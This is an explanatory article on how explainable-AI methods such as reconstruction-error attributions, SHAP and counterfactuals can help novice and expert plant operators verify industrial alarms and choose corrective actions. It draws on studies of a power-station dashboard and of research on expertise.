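# Explainable AI for novice and expert operators: guidance for corrective action and verification of alarms

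## What happens when an alarm sounds, and where does explainable AI come in?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a family of methods that show people why an AI model produced a particular output. One use is explaining industrial alarms. In power stations, chemical plants and factories, operators monitor a running process from a control room or in the field, and act when an alarm signals that the process has left its normal state. Most alarms go off when a single measurement crosses a fixed limit. AI models now raise alarms too, and because the cause of an AI alarm is harder to see, developers attach an explanation to it.

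Operators need alarms because they cannot watch every measurement at once. One or two people may run an entire plant from a single room, according to *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, an article by the human-factors consultancy Human Reliability. A timely response also prevents an automatic shutdown, or trip, which can take a long time to recover from. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) points out that where no trip exists, the operator's response is the last line of defence. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, counts the operator's action as a component of an alarm that protects against a major accident, alongside the sensor and the wiring.

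### One alarm, four steps

In an invented but ordinary case, a pump draws cooling water through a strainer, a mesh basket that catches debris, and pushes it through the jacket of a chemical reactor. A flow transmitter on the outlet pipe normally reads about 100 cubic metres an hour. The control room also displays the pressure drop across the strainer, the pump motor's current and the reactor temperature. No automatic controller acts on the flow reading. A standby pump with its own strainer is ready to start. The flow reading then falls to 78 and an alarm sounds.

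The alarm looks and sounds the same whether debris has blocked the strainer or the transmitter is faulty. If the strainer is blocked, the flow has dropped and the reactor is losing its cooling. If the transmitter is faulty, only the reading has fallen and water flows as before.

The operator first has to **notice** the alarm. The Energy Institute warns that an operator who has recently seen the same alarm go off for no reason may be slower to attend to it. Once operators notice the alarm, they usually acknowledge it by pressing a button, which silences the sound but does not affect the water.

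Next the operator has to **verify** the alarm, which means checking it against other evidence to decide whether it is true. If the strainer has blocked, the pressure drop across it rises, the motor current falls (on most centrifugal pumps), and the reactor starts to warm after a few minutes. If the transmitter has failed, those readings hold steady. The operator might also look at a camera or radio a colleague in the field, but both take time. An alarm from the faulty transmitter is a false alarm, because nothing is wrong with the process, but the transmitter still needs attention. *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Müller, 2025) gives the example of a refrigerated warehouse where a thermometer shows extreme spikes too short to be physically possible. The logistics team can ignore the spikes, but the maintenance team needs to replace the sensor.

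The operator then **diagnoses** the cause. A real loss of flow could come from the strainer, a half-closed valve or a worn pump. A high pressure drop across the strainer would help with both verification and diagnosis, because it confirms the loss of flow and points to its cause. Other readings only verify the alarm. For example, a rising reactor temperature would confirm that cooling has failed without showing why.

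Last, the operator has to **act**. For the blocked strainer, the corrective action is to start the standby pump and send someone to clean the mesh. For the faulty transmitter, the operator leaves the pump running, watches the other readings and calls an instrument technician. Sometimes the right action only holds off the problem until someone can repair the fault. For *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested operator support in a simulated formaldehyde plant. In one scenario, only a field operator could repair a cooling-water fault, so the participant in the control room had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes after the initial alarm.

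Published models of alarm response divide the sequence a little differently. The international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), lists detect, diagnose and respond, while Human Reliability lists identifying the signal, diagnosing it, planning and executing. Neither makes verification a separate step, but it needs to be one here because an operator who goes straight to diagnosis will look for the cause of a flow loss that may never have happened.

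### Limits, priorities and floods

A fixed-limit alarm follows a simple rule. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes a simulated chemical plant with 22 such alarms, gives the rule for a high alarm with limit *L* and margin *h*. The alarm starts when the measured value reaches *L* and clears only once the value falls below *L* − *h*. The margin (hysteresis) stops the alarm from flickering on and off when a reading hovers at the limit. The pump has a low alarm, so the directions are reversed. With a limit of 80 and a margin of 3, the alarm starts when the reading falls to 80 and clears once the reading rises above 83.

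Engineers set the limit so that the alarm sounds before any automatic protection acts. In *OperAItor*, a worsening fault can first raise an alarm, then activate an interlock (an automatic block on unsafe operation), and finally stop the plant. The operator has only the time between the alarm and the interlock to complete all four steps.

Because several alarms may compete for that time, each one carries a priority. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of a widely used industry guide, includes methods for setting priority that consider how severe the consequence would be and how soon it would arrive. The scheme only works if high priorities are scarce. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the British-based professional body for chemical engineers, recommends about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high. Its other main figures, which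 it draws from the international standards and the EEMUA guide, are these:

| Measure | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes, per operator console | about 1 | about 2 | more than 2 |
| Highest number of alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | up to 20 | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | up to 2.5% | more than 2.5% |

An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. The IChemE Safety Centre defines a flood as starting at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. These figures suit large process plants with a central control room, and smaller sites may need others. The figures also rest partly on judgement. The Energy Institute, working from an earlier edition of the EEMUA guide, rates one alarm every five minutes as "manageable", but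 the same rate is listed as sub-optimal in the table above.

The target is based on an operator needing about ten minutes to assess an alarm, take corrective action and see the process start to recover. At ten alarms in ten minutes, the operator has one minute for each. Above a hundred in ten minutes, or one every six seconds, the Energy Institute expects operators to abandon the alarm system. Operators have to take in any explanation within the same time, so a paragraph of text that helps when alarms are rare may be useless during an alarm flood.

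Alarm floods happen partly because one fault can trip many limits. The blocked strainer may raise a low-flow alarm, a strainer alarm and a high-temperature alarm, then more as the disturbance travels downstream. Treating each alarm as a separate problem would be a mistake. *OperAItor* similarly notes that, in its own plant, the right intervention depends on the underlying condition, which no single alarm determines.

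### What changes when an AI model raises the alarm

With the fixed limit, an operator can at least see that the flow went below 80. An AI alarm usually has no such simple explanation, because the model reacts to a pattern across many sensors.

Suppose the flow reads 90, the pressure drop across the strainer is slightly up and the motor current is slightly down. No reading has crossed its own limit, but the three rarely move that way together in normal operation. A model that has learned the normal pattern can raise an alarm now, long before the flow reaches 80. But a drifting transmitter would also break the pattern, because the flow would read 90 while the pressure drop and current, which normally follow the flow, did not change. The model could give both cases the same score. The operator would then know that something is unusual, but not whether to start the standby pump or call the technician.

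The alarm still depends on a limit, but the limit applies to a computed number. For example, *SPECTRA* (2026), a system that monitors structures for damage, condenses its sensor data into three indices. It divides each index by the highest value that healthy operation should produce, so anything above 1 is abnormal. One index can exceed its limit just because the operating conditions changed, so *SPECTRA* raises an alarm only if the measurements also disagree with a simulation of the healthy structure for several time windows in a row. These steps reduce false alarms, but a red light alone doesn't show them to the operator.

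The difficulty predates AI, since process plants have used statistics across many sensors for decades, but learned models make it worse. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) explains that they need no explicit model of the process and can capture non-linear relations and patterns over time that older projections miss. It also cites a benchmark of thirty detection methods, most of them deep neural networks. Their average scores on two real pilot plants were far below those commonly published for a standard simulator, and no method was consistently best. Operators therefore have good reason to want to check an AI alarm before acting on it.

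Müller, who writes from experience with anomaly detection at Microsoft, expects users to ask why the system raised an alert and what caused it. Explainable AI in the narrow sense addresses only the first question. An attribution, which gives each sensor a share of the model's output, might show that the flow reading contributed most to the alarm. It would not by itself show that debris had blocked the strainer or that the operator should clean it.

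### Who counts as a novice, and who as an expert

People bring at least three kinds of knowledge to that gap, and studies often run them together.

*Practical experience* is skill gained on the job, such as knowing that a particular pump always sounds rough in cold weather. *Domain expertise* is knowledge of how the equipment or process works and fails. *Knowledge of AI* covers what a model's score means, what an attribution does and does not show, and how models go wrong.

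A person can have a lot of one kind of expertise and little of another. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) describes a particle-accelerator control room where crew chiefs support alarm response with their experience of the room, while machine coordinators contribute what they know about machines that need or are undergoing maintenance. The 92 volunteers of Amazu and colleagues were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25, so they had studied the chemistry but few are likely to have spent years at a console. The researchers sensibly asked them to rate their expertise in chemical processes and in control-room operations.

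Here, a novice is an operator with little practical experience, little domain expertise, or both, and an expert is an operator with a lot of both. Individual studies define the terms differently, and a "novice" in a laboratory study may be a student who has never seen an industrial plant.

Both definitions deliberately exclude knowledge of AI. An operator with thirty years of experience may never have seen an anomaly score, while a data scientist who can easily interpret one may not know where the standby pump is. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of human-centred systems for factories, concludes that standard attributions are readable for data scientists but "rarely actionable for factory floor operators". An explanation may therefore confuse an expert operator only because it assumes knowledge of AI.

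### Following the AI too often, or too seldom

An operator can respond wrongly to an AI alarm through overreliance or underreliance. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong. For example, the transmitter has failed, the AI reports a loss of cooling water, and the operator shuts down a healthy reactor. Underreliance means rejecting the AI when it is right, as when the strainer has blocked but the operator remembers last month's faulty transmitter and dismisses the alarm. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the terms in this broad sense.

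Some researchers define overreliance more narrowly. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), it occurs only when wrong advice changes a person's correct initial decision. This definition isolates the AI's influence, but it requires people to decide before they receive the advice. The broader definition fits alarms better because an operator seldom has an opinion about a pump until the alarm sounds.

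To find out whether an *explanation* changes any of this, a study needs an advice-only condition, in which people get the AI's output without an explanation. In the pump case, one group would see "probable loss of cooling water", and another would see the same message plus the readings behind it. Any difference between the groups would then be due to the explanation. Comparing people who have explained AI advice with people who have no AI cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. The formaldehyde study has this limitation. One group of 23 had AI support on top of on-screen procedures and another had the procedures alone, so the comparison measures the effect of the AI support as a whole.

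*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on general AI advice rather than alarms, shows why the condition matters. With advice alone, participants responded appropriately (following correct advice or overriding wrong advice) in 61.8% of cases. Adding explanations raised that to 63.9%, and adding both explanations and a breakdown of the advice by type of input raised it to 66.9%. The groups differed in how often they followed the AI, not in how well they told good advice from bad. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, someone who always followed it would have outscored every group, but in a control room that person would also have acted on every false alarm.

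### Two kinds of need

The usual argument for tailoring explanations is that experts and novices need to know different things about an alarm. An expert already knows what low cooling-water flow means and what to do about it, so the expert mostly needs to know whether the alarm is true. A novice needs to know that too, but also what the alarm means and how to respond. The expert would therefore want evidence for verification, and the novice would want interpretable guidance, which is a recommended action with reasons that the operator can follow and check.

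The contrast between novice and expert operators has some support. The Energy Institute describes experienced operators as matching the current situation to earlier ones and picking out the alarms that matter, while less experienced operators take longer to evaluate what they receive. The contrast also fits a broader argument. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) argues that one should ask to whom a system is interpretable and for what purpose, not simply whether it is. But the contrast still needs testing, and there are reasons to doubt both sides of it.

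Experts need guidance more often than their experience might suggest. The highest-priority alarms are typically the rarest, so a veteran may have handled thousands of alarms but never the one that now matters most. Experience can also mislead operators who settle on a familiar diagnosis and then look only for evidence that supports it. Alarm floods, in which too many alarms arrive together, overwhelm novices and experts alike. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) proposes a single support tool to train junior operators and to help experienced ones during floods.

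Novices also cannot leave verification to others, especially on a night shift with nobody senior in the room. Clear instructions for a blocked strainer help only if the strainer is actually blocked. If the real fault is in the transmitter, a novice who follows them without checking will start the standby pump, send a colleague to clean a strainer that is already clean, and leave the faulty transmitter in service.

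## How is an AI alarm explained?

Most explanations of an AI alarm reuse numbers that the model computed to raise it. The model is often an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input.

### How an autoencoder raises an alarm

Developers train the autoencoder only on readings from normal operation. The network takes in the readings from all the sensors, usually compresses them into a smaller set of numbers, and then rebuilds the original readings. In training, it learns how the readings depend on one another, for example which motor current goes with which flow, so it reproduces normal readings almost unchanged. When readings break the learned pattern, the rebuilt values differ from the actual ones, and this difference is the reconstruction error.

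For each new set of readings, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The network rebuilds every reading.
2. The software subtracts each rebuilt value from the actual one and divides the result by the typical size of that sensor's error in normal operation. This puts cubic metres and amperes on the same scale.
3. It squares these standardised errors and adds them up. The total is the anomaly score.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the alarm goes off.

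The threshold usually comes from normal data as well. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested networks closely related to the autoencoder that predict the next readings from the previous 50 instead of rebuilding the current ones. They set the threshold for these networks so that 99.95% of the scores from normal operation fell below it. At one score per second, that leaves about 43 seconds a day above the threshold when nothing is wrong.

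An anomaly score alone does not prove that the process is faulty or healthy. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that an autoencoder can rebuild some abnormal readings well, including readings far outside its training data. Those readings get low scores, so no alarm goes off and the operator gets no explanation.

### From error to attribution

The score is a sum of the sensors' squared errors, so the simplest attribution divides each sensor's squared error by the total. Suppose the model for the cooling-water pump uses readings of flow, discharge pressure (the pressure at the pump's outlet), motor current and bearing temperature, and the strainer begins to block. In the invented figures below, a minus sign means the actual reading is lower than the rebuilt one.

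| Reading | Standardised error | Squared error | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | −3 | 9 | 64% |
| Discharge pressure | −1 | 1 | 7% |
| Motor current | −2 | 4 | 29% |
| Bearing temperature | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | | 14 | 100% |

*TeVAE* (2024), which presents a detector of this family, describes the common next step of assuming that the channel with the highest score is the root cause. This would be a mistake for the pump, because a faulty transmitter that disturbs only the flow reading, with an error of about −3.7, also produces a score of 14, with the flow contributing 100%. The flow is the top bar of the chart for both causes, but with a blocked strainer the motor current also has a sizeable share.

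Real attributions are seldom that clean. The network rebuilds every reading from all of its inputs, so a falsely low flow reading also makes the expected motor current and discharge pressure lower than the pump's actual values. The errors might then be −3 for the flow, +1 for the discharge pressure and +2 for the motor current. Their squares are the same as those in the table, so a chart of shares would look identical for a blocked strainer and a faulty transmitter. The signs distinguish the two faults, since the current is above its expected value when the transmitter is faulty, but squaring removes the signs. A display for operators should therefore show the direction of each error.

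Another remedy is to search for the smallest correction that would make the readings look normal. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) does this with a method called ARCANA, which adds a correction to each reading and looks for the set of corrections that minimises

(1 − α) × ½ × (squared reconstruction error of the corrected readings) + α × (sum of the absolute corrections).

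The first term is small when the corrected readings fit the normal pattern, and the second is small when the corrections are few and slight. Setting α to 0.8, as in the district-heating work, gives the second term a large weight. The software then averages the size of each sensor's correction over the duration of the anomaly, scales the averages to sum to one, and lists the top three sensors as candidate causes.

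For the faulty transmitter, raising the flow reading alone would restore the pattern, and the healthy sensors would drop out of the list. For the blocked strainer, the flow, current and pressure would all need correcting. ARCANA assumes that a fault disturbs only a few sensors, which suits a broken instrument better than a disturbance that has already spread through the plant.

### Shapley values

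Many models don't produce a separate error for each sensor. Shapley values, a method from game theory, can divide any model's output among its inputs. The method switches sensors from normal values to their actual readings and measures how much each one adds to the score.

Let *v*(*S*) be the anomaly score when the sensors in group *S* keep their actual readings and all the others take normal values. For a model with *n* sensors, the Shapley value of sensor *i* is

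φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out sensor *i*, and |S| is the number of sensors in the group. The last bracket is what sensor *i* adds to that group. The fraction in front is a weight, and it makes the whole sum equal to the sensor's average contribution over all the orders in which one could switch the sensors on.

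Suppose a model uses only the flow and the motor current. Its score is 0 when both have normal values, 6 when only the flow is changed to its actual value, 2 when only the current is, and 12 when both are. The flow adds 6 if it is changed first and 12 − 2 = 10 if it is changed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 8. The current adds 2 or 6, so its Shapley value is 4. The two values add up to the full score of 12. Individually, the sensors account for 8 of those points. The other 4 arise because low flow and low current are more unusual together than apart, and the formula splits these 4 points equally between the two sensors.

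The number of groups doubles with every sensor. Twenty sensors have more than a million groups, so software has to estimate the Shapley values. The usual method, SHAP, replaces various groups of inputs, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025), which applies a version of SHAP to falsified signals in nuclear reactors, explains that with the right weights, the regression's coefficients are Shapley values. The result also depends on which "normal" values are used for the replaced readings, and the finished chart doesn't show the operator what those values were.

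Industrial models are harder to explain because they read a stretch of time, in which each sensor appears many times. *ShaTS* (2025) computes one Shapley value for all of a sensor's readings together, while the conventional approach computes a value for every reading and adds them up afterwards. In one attack on an industrial test system, conventional SHAP spread the blame over many components, while *ShaTS* concentrated it on one, MV301. The attackers had tampered with MV303, so the *ShaTS* result was clearer but still wrong, although it did give a single component to check.

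### The dashboard at Boxberg

Attribution is only one kind of explanation. The best documented attempt to give real operators several kinds comes from a coal-fired power station at Boxberg in eastern Germany. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* (Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard that the engineering company ABB developed with LEAG, which runs the station. The team worked on a 900-megawatt unit that four or five operators monitor around the clock. LEAG supplied more than three terabytes of sensor and alarm data covering ten years, and an autoencoder trained on normal operation produced the anomaly scores.

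The dashboard had eight elements, which the developers numbered D1 to D8:

| Element | What the operator sees | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Anomaly scores over time for one area of the plant | When was something unusual, and how unusual? |
| D2 | Similar earlier situations, highlighted in green | Has this happened before? |
| D3 | A ring chart of each sensor's contribution | Where does the anomaly come from? |
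| D4 | A sensor's actual trend beside its expected trend | What should the reading have been? |
| D5 | The number of ordinary alarms during the anomaly | How much else went off at the time? |
| D6 | The text of those alarms | Which alarms belong to this anomaly? |
| D7 | Buttons to confirm or reject the anomaly | (feedback to the developers) |
| D8 | A field for written notes | (feedback, and a record for colleagues) |

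Most of this comes from one calculation. Each sensor's reconstruction errors, added up over the duration of the anomaly, give the ring chart in D3. The same errors serve as a fingerprint, and a clustering algorithm groups anomalies with similar fingerprints to find the past cases in D2. In an example from Dix and colleagues, an anomaly resembles one from two weeks earlier, when a field operator found a clogged roller mill. The earlier case suggests where to look if somebody recorded the fault, but it doesn't prove the cause, because different causes can leave similar fingerprints, as happened with the pump.

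To show the expected trend in D4, the dashboard plots the values that the autoencoder rebuilt. This requires no extra computation, but the network rebuilt them from abnormal readings, so the line only approximates what a healthy plant would have shown. Dix and colleagues class D4 as a counterfactual explanation, though they acknowledge that the term usually has a stricter meaning, the smallest change to the input that would have switched the alarm off. For the pump, such an explanation might be that no alarm would have sounded if the flow had read 96 instead of 90.

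*Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives examples of what the stricter kind of explanation can reveal. In one industrial example, a signal had gone flat while another that normally moves with it kept moving. The counterfactual showed how the flat signal would have looked if the two had still moved together, and someone who knew the equipment could easily conclude that the sensor was broken. Another example pointed to excessive vibration, which often comes from an unbalanced rotor. In both examples, the explanation showed what was unusual about the data, but identifying the fault took domain expertise. A counterfactual also doesn't tell the operator what to do, because it changes a reading in the model, not the physical process.

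#### What five operators thought of it

In September 2023 the developers showed the dashboard to a group of LEAG operators during a training day at the company's simulator centre, then interviewed five of them individually for about 15 minutes each. The five included trainees with a few months' experience and operators who had been at the plant since its construction 40 years earlier. They worked in the control room or in the field. They rated each element of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful").

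All respondents gave the sensor contributions in D3 the highest rating because, they said, the chart would help them decide where to send the field operator. Most also gave the highest rating to the actual and expected trends, because comparing a reading with its normal value in their existing system took many manual steps. The related alarms were rated higher than the developers had expected. Operators could already see every alarm on their screens, but the dashboard saved them from searching for the ones connected with a given anomaly.

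Their doubts mostly concerned the feedback buttons. A "chronic dissenter" who rejected every anomaly might teach the model to stop reporting real ones, and several operators might leave contradictory notes about the same event. All five wanted the AI to alert them but never intervene by itself.

One request concerned the ring chart's sensor labels, which were codes from KKS, the German power industry's naming standard. The coal-pulverising system, for example, is Q0HFC10. An experienced control-room operator reads these codes fluently, but a young field operator on the way out to the plant may not. The developers later added a component that decodes the names (N1) and a short text summary (N2). Fixed rules fill in the summary's template, so a score above the 75th percentile becomes "very high". The summary is quick to read, but it adds no evidence to the charts, and readers cannot see how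 loosely a rule may define its terms.

The interviews are good evidence of what these operators found useful, but they can't show that the explanations improved anyone's performance, because nobody had to decide whether an alarm was true and the dashboard ran on exported data instead of the live plant. There was no advice-only condition, so some of the enthusiasm may have been for the anomaly detection itself. Five people are also far too few to separate the preferences of novices from those of experts. EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, the guidebook of the project that produced the dashboard, also reports that sensor contributions were the most helpful feature, but it draws on the same interviews and so adds no independent support.

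### Explaining the model and explaining the process

Dix and colleagues hoped the explanations would give operators insight into the state of the plant as well as the model's reasoning. But an attribution shows only which readings raised the score, not what is wrong with the coal mill.

In *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, Sipple and Youssef (2022) assign an algorithm to extract an attribution from the model and a person to combine it with knowledge of the equipment to form a hypothesis about the fault. In one of their cases, the temperature sensor in an office building's ventilation unit failed intermittently, and the visible symptom was an airflow far above its target. An attribution that ranked airflow first would describe the anomaly correctly, but a technician who took it for a diagnosis would inspect the wrong part.

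The same gap remains when the attribution identifies the right variable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Maged, Haridy and Shen, 2024) describes a computer-controlled cutting machine that overheats. The explanation attributes the alarm to the temperature reading. The cause could be a bad thermostat, a coolant problem or a clogged nozzle, and the attribution does not show which.

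A model that names a fault as well as raising an alarm may still not explain the fault correctly. Li and Groth (2026) argue in *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems* that a model can predict the right fault label without separating the root cause from its symptoms, and that an explanation can look plausible to an analyst without being valid. The EXPLAIN Project found in its work with operators that attributions often reflect correlations, whereas operators think in terms of cause and effect. It also found that operators often don't distinguish the AI model from the explanation method, so they may mistake a fault in one for a fault in the other.

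### How often does the attribution name the right sensor?

Testing whether the largest errors point to the right component requires anomalies with a known origin. Researchers have created these at water-treatment test plants by falsifying individual sensor readings and equipment commands and recording what followed. An earlier study reported that the largest errors led to the right component in eight out of ten attacks. Fung and colleagues repeated the test on many more manipulations, 67 at two real water plants and 89 in a simulated chemical process. At the moment of detection, the sensor with the largest error was the right one in only 24% to 39% of detected cases, depending on which of three deep networks raised the alarm. Even a list of ten candidates did not include the right component in more than a quarter of cases.

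More elaborate methods did no better at that moment. The true component ranked, on average, 14% to 19% of the way down the list with raw errors and 19% to 22% with SHAP.

Timing explains part of the failure. One attack falsified a chemical sensor, but that sensor's own error was too small to trigger the alarm. The total error crossed the threshold more than 100 seconds later, after the rest of the plant had responded to the false reading, so the alarm reflected that response as well as the original manipulation. The methods borrowed from other fields of machine learning outperformed raw errors when their input began at the start of the attack. An engineer reviewing an incident the next day can often find that starting point, but an operator facing a live alarm usually can't.

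Later methods have not removed the problem. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports results for 36 attacks on one of the same water plants. The score for its three highest-ranked components was perfect in 13 attacks and zero in 14. The scoring differs from that of Fung and colleagues, so the two sets of figures can't be compared to measure progress, but an operator still can't rely on a method that scored zero on more than a third of the attacks to locate a fault. Accuracy on natural faults could be higher or lower, because these were deliberate attacks, which resemble the faulty transmitter more than the blocked strainer.

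Attribution methods also disagree with each other. *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) compared seven of them on medical records in which one input had an artificial anomaly. For the same detector, the best method ranked that input first in 86% of cases and the worst in 31%. Some disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. Maged and colleagues found that two methods ranked the inputs of one simulated dataset differently, but one measured importance over the whole dataset, while the other, LIME, fits a simple model around a single case. An input with little overall importance can still matter a great deal in a particular case. An operator who sees two conflicting charts cannot tell whether one method is wrong or the two are measuring different things.

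An attribution can be faithful, meaning that it accurately reports what drove the model, even when the alarm is false. Suppose the pump's flow transmitter read 5% too high during the months when the autoencoder learned the pump's normal pattern, and a technician then recalibrates it. The flow now appears low for the given motor current, so the alarm goes off, and the attribution correctly assigns nearly all of the score to the flow. No attribution method can prevent this kind of error, because the fault is in what the model learned.

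### Checking explanations against engineering knowledge

One way to find such models before operators depend on them is to compare their attributions with what engineers already know. Ball bearings make a good test. When the outer ring has a crack, every passing ball strikes it, so the vibration repeats at a frequency that engineers can calculate from the rotation speed and the bearing's shape. They diagnose the fault by looking for a peak at that frequency.

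Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, asked whether neural networks use the same evidence. An ordinary attribution was no help, because it marked individual points on a raw vibration signal 16,000 samples long. They therefore placed a mathematical conversion in front of each network, so that the attribution fell on frequencies. Then they measured the share that landed on the characteristic frequency and its multiples:

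share = (total absolute attribution on those frequencies) / (total absolute attribution on all frequencies).

Three networks trained on artificially damaged bearings all did almost perfectly on that data. On bearings with genuine damage, they detected 96%, 81% and 64% of the faults. The networks that agreed more with engineering practice detected more of these faults, so checking agreement had exposed a weakness that was not visible in the training results. This match could easily be luck, since three networks can be ranked in only six ways. Agreement also did not guarantee robustness, as even the best network detected only 58% of the faults when the machine ran at a speed absent from the training data.

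Sipple and Youssef tested explanations against human judgement. Expert technicians marked the readings that were relevant to diagnosing each fault, and the researchers measured how far each attribution lay from those marks. Their own method, a form of integrated gradients, adds up each input's influence along a path from a normal reading to the abnormal one. It came closer to the technicians' choices than SHAP or LIME did. It appeals to operators partly because it compares the anomaly with the nearest normal state of the equipment, so a unit in heating mode is not judged against one in cooling mode.

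Explanations can also incorporate engineering knowledge. In *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025) used a network that recognises 15 abnormal events in a simulated nuclear power plant with 391 measurements. Raw attributions highlighted parts of the plant with no clear connection to the event. They therefore modelled how mass and energy flow between 30 systems and components, traced the paths along which each event could spread, and displayed only the components on the path with the highest total attribution.

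For a leaking steam generator tube, the filtered display kept the steam generator, a feedwater heater and the pressurizer. It removed the essential service water system, which was outside the expected flow but had been among the network's most important inputs. Operators would probably find the filtered display easier to follow, although the case studies used simulated events and did not measure operators' decisions. If the network relied on the service water readings because of an accidental pattern in its training data, the filter would hide evidence of that flaw that was visible in the unfiltered attribution.

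## What do novices and experts each need from an explanation?

An explanation can be clear to two operators but useful to only one. Suppose a chart shows that the flow reading makes up most of a pump's anomaly score. An experienced operator may immediately think to check the pressure drop across the strainer. A new operator may read the chart just as easily but not know where to look next. Research on expertise explains this difference in several ways, each of which affects what an explanation should contain.

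### Skills, rules and knowledge

*Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (Rasmussen, 1983) distinguishes three levels of behaviour. At the skill level, people act without conscious thought, as when a practised operator nudges a valve to hold a flow steady. At the rule level, they recognise a familiar situation and apply a rule they know, such as "if the flow is low and the strainer's pressure drop is high, start the standby pump". At the knowledge level, no rule fits, so they must reason from their understanding of how the process works, which takes more time and effort.

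In one of Rasmussen's examples, an operator uses the same flow meter in three different ways. The reading can guide moment-to-moment control. It can also trigger a rule, such as recalibrating the meter if it shows a flow when the valve is closed. If the reading still looks wrong after calibration, the operator has to think about what else could cause it, such as a leak.

The levels describe behaviour, so one person can move between them during a single alarm. A novice following a written procedure works at the rule level, but the rule is someone else's, and the novice may not notice when its conditions don't hold. An expert drops to the knowledge level whenever an alarm is unfamiliar. AI alarms are likely to cause this often, because experienced operators know what to do when the flow is below 80 but not when an anomaly score is 14. An explanation that translates the score into familiar readings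 lets the expert use familiar rules again, but a novice also needs a rule for responding to those readings.

### Recognising a situation

The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire. They rarely compared options. Instead, they usually recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the first workable action that came to mind. In Klein's recognition-primed decision model (1993), an expert who recognises a situation knows which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what action is typical. The expert may then imagine carrying out the action to look for problems. If events do not unfold as expected, the expert reconsiders what kind of situation it is.

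When the low-flow alarm sounds after a storm, an experienced operator may suspect a blocked strainer before looking at any other reading. The operator then expects a high pressure drop and a low motor current. The most useful explanation would show at a glance whether both are present, because a normal current would be a reason to abandon that diagnosis. A novice who has never dealt with a blocked strainer does not know which readings to expect, so the explanation would have to include that information, for example that a blocked strainer raises the pressure drop and a faulty transmitter does not.

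Klein's evidence comes mainly from people recalling their own decisions. Fire officers can also see and hear the fire, whereas a control-room operator mostly sees numbers. *Reversing the Lens* (Rahman, Mishra and Hu, 2025) provides some more direct evidence on what operators learn with experience. The researchers analysed about 350,000 log entries that operators of a particle accelerator in California wrote between 2009 and 2022. The operators were tuning an X-ray laser with 27 adjustable parameters. The researchers treated two parameters as linked if operators mentioned them together, and compared operators with less than one year of experience, one to four years, and more than four.

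All three groups sorted the parameters into nearly the same three families, including one for steering the beam and one for its energy. Experienced operators linked the parameters within each family much more closely, and the largest change came between the novices and the middle group. This suggests that new operators soon learn which controls belong together but take longer to learn how they are used together. Even a novice may therefore learn little new from an explanation that names only the affected system, such as "cooling water", without describing how the readings within it relate to one another. Logs are an indirect measure, though, because experienced operators may simply write fuller entries. Tuning a laser also differs from responding to an alarm.

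Familiarity also affects how people respond to explanations that use past cases. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 people an AI model's classifications of handwritten digits, explained with similar examples. Some digits were in the familiar Western form and others in Kannada, an Indian script. The script affected how long people took, whether they thought the classification was correct and how helpful they found the examples. Handwritten digits are very different from industrial alarms, but a similar problem could arise with the past anomalies on the Boxberg dashboard, because an operator who doesn't know which features of two trends matter cannot judge whether the cases are alike.

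### When extra help gets in the way

Research on learning suggests that a full explanation written for novices can hinder experts, even if they are free to ignore what they don't need. Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller (2003) reviewed experiments in which instruction that helped beginners stopped helping, or did harm, as the learners gained knowledge. They named this the expertise reversal effect. In one line of experiments, beginning trainees in electrical trades learned more from wiring diagrams with explanatory text built in, but after more training they did better with the diagrams alone.

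The researchers attribute these results to the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few items at once. A beginner has no organised knowledge of circuits, so the text provides some of that organisation. More advanced learners already have that knowledge, but they still read the text because it is hard to ignore, and reconciling it with what they know uses up attention.

For the pump, a novice might benefit from a message explaining that low flow with a high pressure drop suggests a blocked strainer, that the reactor will start to warm within minutes, and that the standby pump has a separate strainer. An expert who already knows all this has to read through it to find the one new fact, the current pressure drop, and that delay could matter during an alarm flood.

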